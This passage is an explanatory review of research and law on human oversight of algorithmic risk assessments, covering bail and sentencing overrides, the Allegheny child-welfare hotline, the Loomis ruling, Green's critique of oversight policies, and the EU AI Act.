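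These findings strengthen the 2019 result on calibrated reliance. Unlike the online participants, the judges had useful information that the algorithm lacked, and most still chose their overrides badly. This conclusion assumes that the judges considered only the risk of misconduct, as the law required. If some also weighed a defendant's job or family, their decisions would look like poor predictions when they partly reflected other goals. Angelova and colleagues got similar results with several definitions of misconduct, including one that weighted each type by its cost to society, but no such check can rule out every other motive.

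### Race and overrides

Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2024) studied sentencing in Virginia, where a risk assessment introduced in 2003 was meant to keep low-risk people out of prison. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Stevenson and Doleac found that a person's age, marital status, employment and race all predicted whether judges departed from the advice. Departures linked to age, marital status and employment tended toward leniency, while those linked to race meant longer sentences for black defendants.

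According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), Alex Albright's 2019 study of Kentucky bail decisions traced a widening racial gap to two sources. Judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for black defendants than for white defendants, and judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more closely.

The first of these sources resembles the disparate interactions that Green and Chen saw online, while the second comes from differences between judges. If the judges who follow lenient recommendations mostly serve white areas, the statewide racial gap can grow even if every judge treats black and white defendants alike. An experiment that measures only how individuals respond to defendants of different races would not detect this. Court records have a different weakness, because judges see facts that researchers do not. Some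 of the differences by race in Virginia and Kentucky may reflect those facts.

### Caseworkers who caught wrong scores

De-Arteaga and colleagues found better results in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers at a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home was high enough, the report was "mandatory," and workers needed a supervisor's approval to drop it.

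The county later discovered that a technical fault had fed wrong values, often zeros, into some of the calculations. De-Arteaga and colleagues could therefore compare the score workers saw with the score they should have seen. They call a score "erroneous" if it was miscalculated, not if its prediction turned out to be wrong. Most of the errors were small.

The workers' decisions followed the correct score more closely than the displayed one. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. The later investigations supported these choices. The county opened a case for more than half of the underestimated reports that workers sent for investigation, compared with 15% of the others. The workers were less consistent when the displayed score was too high. They investigated 66% of all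 reports marked mandatory and 57% of those marked by mistake.

The decisions of a worker who never looked at the score would also have matched the correct score more closely than an incorrect one, because the correct score summarizes records she could read. But the workers did respond to the tool. After its introduction, they investigated 71% of the reports whose correct score made investigation mandatory, up from 58% of equivalent reports before, while the share of all reports they investigated stayed at about 45%.

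The call workers had several advantages over Green and Chen's participants. They had heard the caller's account, and they could open the county's records, where a family's history appeared correctly even when the tool had counted it as zero. They were also used to making these decisions without a score. The profiles shown to Green and Chen's online participants contained no faulty inputs to catch.

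The errors also differed in kind. A worker can read a family's file and find that its history was left out of the score, but no file shows whether a defendant will return to court. The Allegheny study is good evidence that experienced staff can catch faulty inputs when they have independent access to the facts, but much weaker evidence that they can tell which correctly calculated predictions will turn out wrong.

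### A randomized trial in Wisconsin

None of these studies of officials randomly assigned which cases were decided with a score. The first field trial to do so took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges at a first hearing choose between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases the person without a deposit. Judges received the PSA's scores and recommendation in a randomly chosen set of cases. Kosuke Imai and colleagues published a first analysis in 2023. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analyzed 1,891 cases from the same trial, about 40% of those enrolled, and described their results as interim.

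Randomization offers a neat way around the missing outcomes. A false positive here is a cash bail decision for someone who would not have been arrested again on a signature bond. Nobody can observe this directly. But everyone who would have stayed out of trouble either received cash bail (a false positive) or received a signature bond and was not arrested again (a true negative, which the records show). Because chance assigned the cases, the two groups contain the same proportion of such people on average, so

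change in false positives = −(change in true negatives)

For example, if true negatives rose from 55 to 57 in every 100 cases when the judge saw the score, false positives must have fallen by 2 in every 100, even though nobody knows the number of false positives in either group.

Seeing the recommendation made the judge agree with it 5.6 percentage points more often, but did not significantly change false positives, false negatives (signature bonds followed by a new arrest) or the overall error rate. The same was true for white and non-white defendants and for men and women.

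Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the PSA's recommendation had decided every case. The trial had no such group, so they could only calculate a range for each difference. Following the PSA alone would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often than the unaided judge's decisions did, while the difference in false negatives was generally not significant. The judge was clearly better only if one unnecessary cash bail decision is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as one false negative. Below that ratio, neither was clearly better. Llama 3, an open language model given the same inputs as the PSA, was also harsher than the judge, but it is much less capable than the models of late 2026.

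The trial may also understate the PSA's effect, because the same judge handled cases with and without it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) argues that people change as they gain experience with an algorithm, even in how they decide cases where they don't see its advice. If the Wisconsin judge learned from the PSA, as participants in the 2019 Update condition apparently learned from the algorithm, that learning could also have affected the decisions made without it. Imai and colleagues tested for such an effect and found none, but acknowledged that their test may have been too weak to detect it. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with this problem. They recommend assigning decision-makers rather than cases, with some starting or stopping using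 the algorithm at different times.

### Where the findings agree and clash

Some of the apparent disagreement comes from studies that make different comparisons.

| Study | Aided people compared with unaided people | Aided people compared with the algorithm alone |
|---|---|---|
| Green and Chen's 2019 experiment | More accurate in almost every condition | Less accurate |
| Angelova and colleagues | Not measured | 90% of judges less accurate at the same release rate |
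| Ben-Michael and colleagues | No significant difference | Fewer unnecessary cash bail decisions |

Both findings in the last column could well be right, although they seem to conflict. Angelova and colleagues removed differences in leniency, unlike Ben-Michael and colleagues, and the two studies covered different tools, courts and decisions. An algorithm may rank defendants by risk better than a judge and still impose bail unnecessarily if its designers set the cutoff too low. The PSA's recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions in most cases where the two disagreed.

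The middle column is a more serious challenge to the 2019 accuracy finding. Online, advice improved predictions made on a scale from 0% to 100%, where even small adjustments affect measured accuracy, but in court it helps only if it changes a decision. The Wisconsin judge moved toward the PSA's recommendation in only about 6 more cases in every 100, so even if all of those changes had been correct, the error rate could have fallen by only about 6 percentage points. The judge may also have been more accurate without advice than the online participants were.

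Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also see a bias in the other direction. Laypeople in experiments receive short, relevant and consistent profiles, while judges must find the useful facts among police reports, victim statements and other material. Experiments may therefore make unaided people look better than they would be in court and understate how much an algorithm could help. The trial avoids this problem, but it covers only one tool in one county. Observational studies cover more judges and longer periods, but they rely on assumptions about the people whom judges detained.

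Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed all three kinds of evidence and concluded that risk assessments have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They found little sign that judges rely too much on the tools, and noted that the tool's influence in Virginia fell over time. But a judge who seldom follows the algorithm may still follow it in the wrong cases. In Angelova and colleagues' study, the better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, so a court could not have distinguished them by override rate alone.

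## Human review as a safeguard in law and policy

Many laws let a government use an imperfect algorithm as long as a person makes or checks the final decision. The argument behind them runs as follows:

1. Algorithms make errors.
2. A person with the final say can recognize those errors.
3. That person will correct them without adding worse ones.
4. Human review therefore prevents the harm that the errors would have caused.

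Green and Chen accept that algorithms err. Their reliability results suggest that people often fail to recognize these errors, and the disparate interactions suggest that people add errors of their own. They conclude that people with an algorithm's advice "are unlikely to recognize and discount any errors that arise". Their experiment cannot fully support this conclusion, because the participants had almost no independent information. But lawmakers who count on reviewers to catch errors also need evidence that reviewers can do so.

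Even a reviewer who recognizes many errors can do more harm than good. Suppose an algorithm makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 200 are wrong. A reviewer who overrides half of the wrong ones fixes 100 decisions. If she also overrides 15% of the 800 correct ones, she spoils 120, which leaves 220 wrong decisions instead of 200. To reduce the number of errors, she must override fewer than 12.5% of the correct recommendations. This limit is lower for a better algorithm. If only 50 recommendations are wrong and she still catches half, it falls to about 2.6%. Above the limit, she could still do some good if she catches the most harmful errors.

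### State v. Loomis

Green and Chen cite a Wisconsin sentencing case as an example of misplaced faith in human review. Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without the owner's consent. The COMPAS scores in his presentence report rated him high-risk on all three of the tool's scales. The judge cited the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history when he ruled out probation. The sentences included six years of confinement.

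Loomis argued that the use of the scores violated his right to due process. COMPAS's maker kept its method secret, so he could not check its accuracy. He also objected that the scores drew on data about groups and took gender into account. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) upheld the sentence but set conditions for using COMPAS:

- A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. It also may not be the deciding factor in whether the person can be supervised safely in the community.
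- The judge must explain other factors that independently support the sentence.
- The presentence report must carry written warnings. Among other things, these state that the method is secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than individuals, and that some studies suggest bias against minority offenders.

The justices expected judges to use discretion with each score, just as corrections staff should disregard scores that don't fit the other facts. State guidance predicted that staff would disagree with the tool in about 10% of cases.

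The warnings are the same for every defendant, so a judge who takes them seriously may give all scores less weight, but they don't help her recognize which scores are wrong. The 10% figure has the same weakness, because it concerns how often staff should disagree, not when.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wanted judges to assess the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She wrote that the justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and had received few answers. Her colleagues had also refused to accept a brief from the tool's maker. "The court needed all the help it could get," she wrote. A busy trial judge is unlikely to know more about COMPAS than the justices did.

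In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) finds a contradiction in the ruling. The trial judge later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores, and the Supreme Court of Wisconsin relied on this in upholding the sentence. In a separate opinion, Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. Green objects that a tool can improve decisions only if it changes some of them, so a tool that is not allowed to change any has no use.

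The ruling still lets judges use the scores for some purposes, such as setting the terms of supervision or diverting low-risk offenders from prison. But diverting someone from prison is a decision about whether to incarcerate them, which a score may not determine, so a judge would struggle to follow both instructions.

### What 41 policies ask of the reviewer

Green collected 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. They include laws, bills, and official guidance, as well as manuals and court cases about American risk assessments. He sorted them by what the person overseeing the algorithm is supposed to do.

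Twenty of the policies restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Green first objects that these restrictions miss most of the controversial cases, because a person already makes the final decision in settings such as courts and child welfare. They also give agencies a reason to add a token reviewer who approves everything. Twelve of these policies let people request human intervention after an automated decision. That puts the burden on someone who has already suffered the harm and may not know about the right or have the means to use it.

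Another 14 emphasize human discretion, as the Loomis ruling does. Green objects that people use this discretion badly. Some defer too much to the algorithm. Police in London, for instance, judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges often depart from the algorithm's advice, but Green argues that they typically do so in harmful ways, such as detaining people the tool recommended releasing.

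The remaining seven ask for "meaningful" human input, which is meant to rule out token review. None defines the term precisely, but Green finds three common elements:

- **Authority to override the algorithm.** Judges and many other officials already have this, and it has not made their overrides accurate.
- **An understanding of how the algorithm works.** Green cites studies in which explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations more, and one in which a more transparent model made its errors harder for people to detect.
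- **Independent consideration of all the relevant information.** Experiments have found that over-reliance persists even after training and explicit instructions to check the system.

Some of the guidance also treats almost always agreeing with the algorithm as a sign that the decision is really automated. This is a poor test, because a reviewer could pass it by overriding at random and fail it by rightly agreeing with an excellent algorithm. Green responds that an agency should improve or abandon an algorithm that needs frequent overrides.

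His evidence is stronger against some of these policies than others. He shows that giving reviewers authority and explanations does not guarantee good review, but many of the studies he cites are laboratory experiments, and he acknowledges that Allegheny County's hotline workers overrode many faulty scores. The survey supports the conclusion that lawmakers have assumed human review is effective without showing that it is, but it does not establish that effective review is impossible.

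### False security and misplaced blame

Green's second criticism is that ineffective review is itself harmful. It leads the public and lawmakers to believe that a flawed tool is safe, so agencies can adopt tools they could not otherwise defend. It also lets agencies praise an algorithm for outperforming people, yet cite human judgment when someone questions it. For example, Austria's employment service promoted an algorithm for assessing job seekers as objective and precise, then called it only a "second opinion" when it drew criticism.

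Review can also shift blame to front-line staff. Detroit police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system matched him to the wrong person. The companies behind the system blamed the officers who used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated more thoroughly, but he holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to deploy the system.

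Researchers call this problem a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Green and Chen raised it in 2019, and they also feared that officials might feel less responsible for their decisions. Together, these problems mean that an official could be less careful with a decision and still be blamed for it.

### Institutional oversight

Green proposes "institutional oversight", which would require an agency to justify an algorithm before adopting it. He does not want governments to remove reviewers and let algorithms decide alone.

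The agency would first have to show in writing that using the algorithm in the decision is appropriate. Green would ban some uses outright, including police facial recognition. For other uses, this would depend on how much individual judgment the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm could make a routine, rule-based decision largely on its own, while an untrustworthy one should play no part in a decision that requires much judgment. In intermediate cases, people should decide alone unless rigorous research shows that the algorithm's advice helps.

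The agency would also need evidence that its planned review works. Developers would test the tool with laypeople, as Green and Chen did, and then with practitioners in a laboratory. After adoption, the agency would monitor its staff, for instance by checking their overrides for racial disparities.

The public or an elected body would then have to approve the written justification before the agency could use the tool. One of Green's models is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology.

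This proposal would make agencies show that human review works, which current policies assume, but the result would depend heavily on how they tested it. A laboratory test that showed Allegheny County's hotline workers only the algorithm's inputs would have missed their ability to catch miscalculated scores. Green also does not say how well reviewers must perform. In doubtful cases he defaults to unaided human judgment, which was the least accurate option in the 2019 experiment. He replies that rejecting an algorithm need not mean keeping the status quo, since governments can pursue other reforms.

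### The law in late 2026

Green found in 2022 that no policy required agencies to run pre-deployment tests of how people and an algorithm work together. Three prominent rules still do not explicitly require testing whether reviewers can detect errors.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing". It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. There are several exceptions, but under some of them people can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, which made it harder to avoid Article 22 by adding a token human review. But Article 22 sets no standard for how well a reviewer must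 perform.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closer. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to depend too much on a system's output. Awareness may not be enough, however, given the evidence that over-reliance persists despite training and warnings. The Act requires tests of high-risk systems but does not specify a test of whether overseers catch errors.

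These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets their start date as December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, and August 2, 2028 for AI covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The regulation also directs the European Commission to issue guidelines on the high-risk requirements, and these guidelines could explain how to test overseers.

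A 2020 Washington State law allows state and local agencies to use facial recognition for high-impact decisions only if those decisions "are subject to meaningful human review". Reviewers must have training and the authority to change the decision. The law calls for checks on the technology's accuracy and fairness, but not on the reviewers' ability to spot a false match. An agency could test reviewers fairly easily by mixing known false matches into their work and counting how many they caught. A test for people reviewing risk assessments would be harder to design, because one defendant's behavior cannot show whether a predicted risk of 30% was wrong.

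### Reasons for review besides accuracy

A person may want a human decision for reasons that have little to do with error rates. Green cites research in which people found it dehumanizing to have an algorithm evaluate them, and the argument that individual justice requires human judgment when a decision raises ethical questions or depends on context. For example, a judge can consider that a defendant is caring for a sick parent, even if this has no bearing on the risk of a missed court date. Human review can provide this benefit without catching the algorithm's errors, but only if the reviewer pays real attention to the case instead of approving every score.

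Human review can also support accountability. When officials must give reasons, as the Loomis ruling requires, they create a record that a higher court can examine. The Detroit case shows how accountability can fall on the wrong people, but removing the officers from the process would not by itself have made the chief or the vendors accountable.

The right to contest a decision may improve accuracy as well, because the affected person can help the reviewer find errors by supplying facts that the algorithm lacks. This works better when the dispute is about past facts than when it is about a prediction. Green is also concerned that some people lack the knowledge or means to complain. A right to contest therefore complements routine review but cannot replace it.

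Removing human review could make decisions worse. If Allegheny County's tool had decided alone which reports to investigate, hotline staff could not have corrected its miscalculated scores. Weak review may be better than none where inputs are unreliable and staff can check them, but worse where staff mostly replace good predictions with their own.

### Making review work

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) try to specify what effective oversight would require. They define oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening when necessary. They judge its effectiveness by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, so having a reviewer present is not enough by itself.

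They set out conditions for monitoring a system and for intervening. To monitor it, overseers need access to relevant information and must be able to notice and correctly interpret the warning signs in it. To intervene, they need authority, skill and willingness to act, and an intervention must be available and practical at that moment. The Allegheny workers met more of these conditions than Green and Chen's online participants did.

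The framework also spreads oversight across several roles. A radiologist might correct an AI-generated report on one patient while a developer looks for declining accuracy across many patients and a compliance officer enforces legal requirements. This division allows checks that a judge cannot make from a single case. An analyst with the records of many released defendants can check whether the predicted risks match what happened, and could also look for racial disparities in judges' overrides.

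Gaube and colleagues tried a template based on the framework in hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, it exposed a risk that two overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. The exercises showed that the template can help an organization plan oversight, but they did not measure whether overseers caught more errors. The researchers acknowledge that compliance with oversight laws is difficult to test because the criteria are hard to measure. They also warn that people who rely on AI may lose the expertise they need to oversee it, so an agency that tested its reviewers before deployment would need to test them again.
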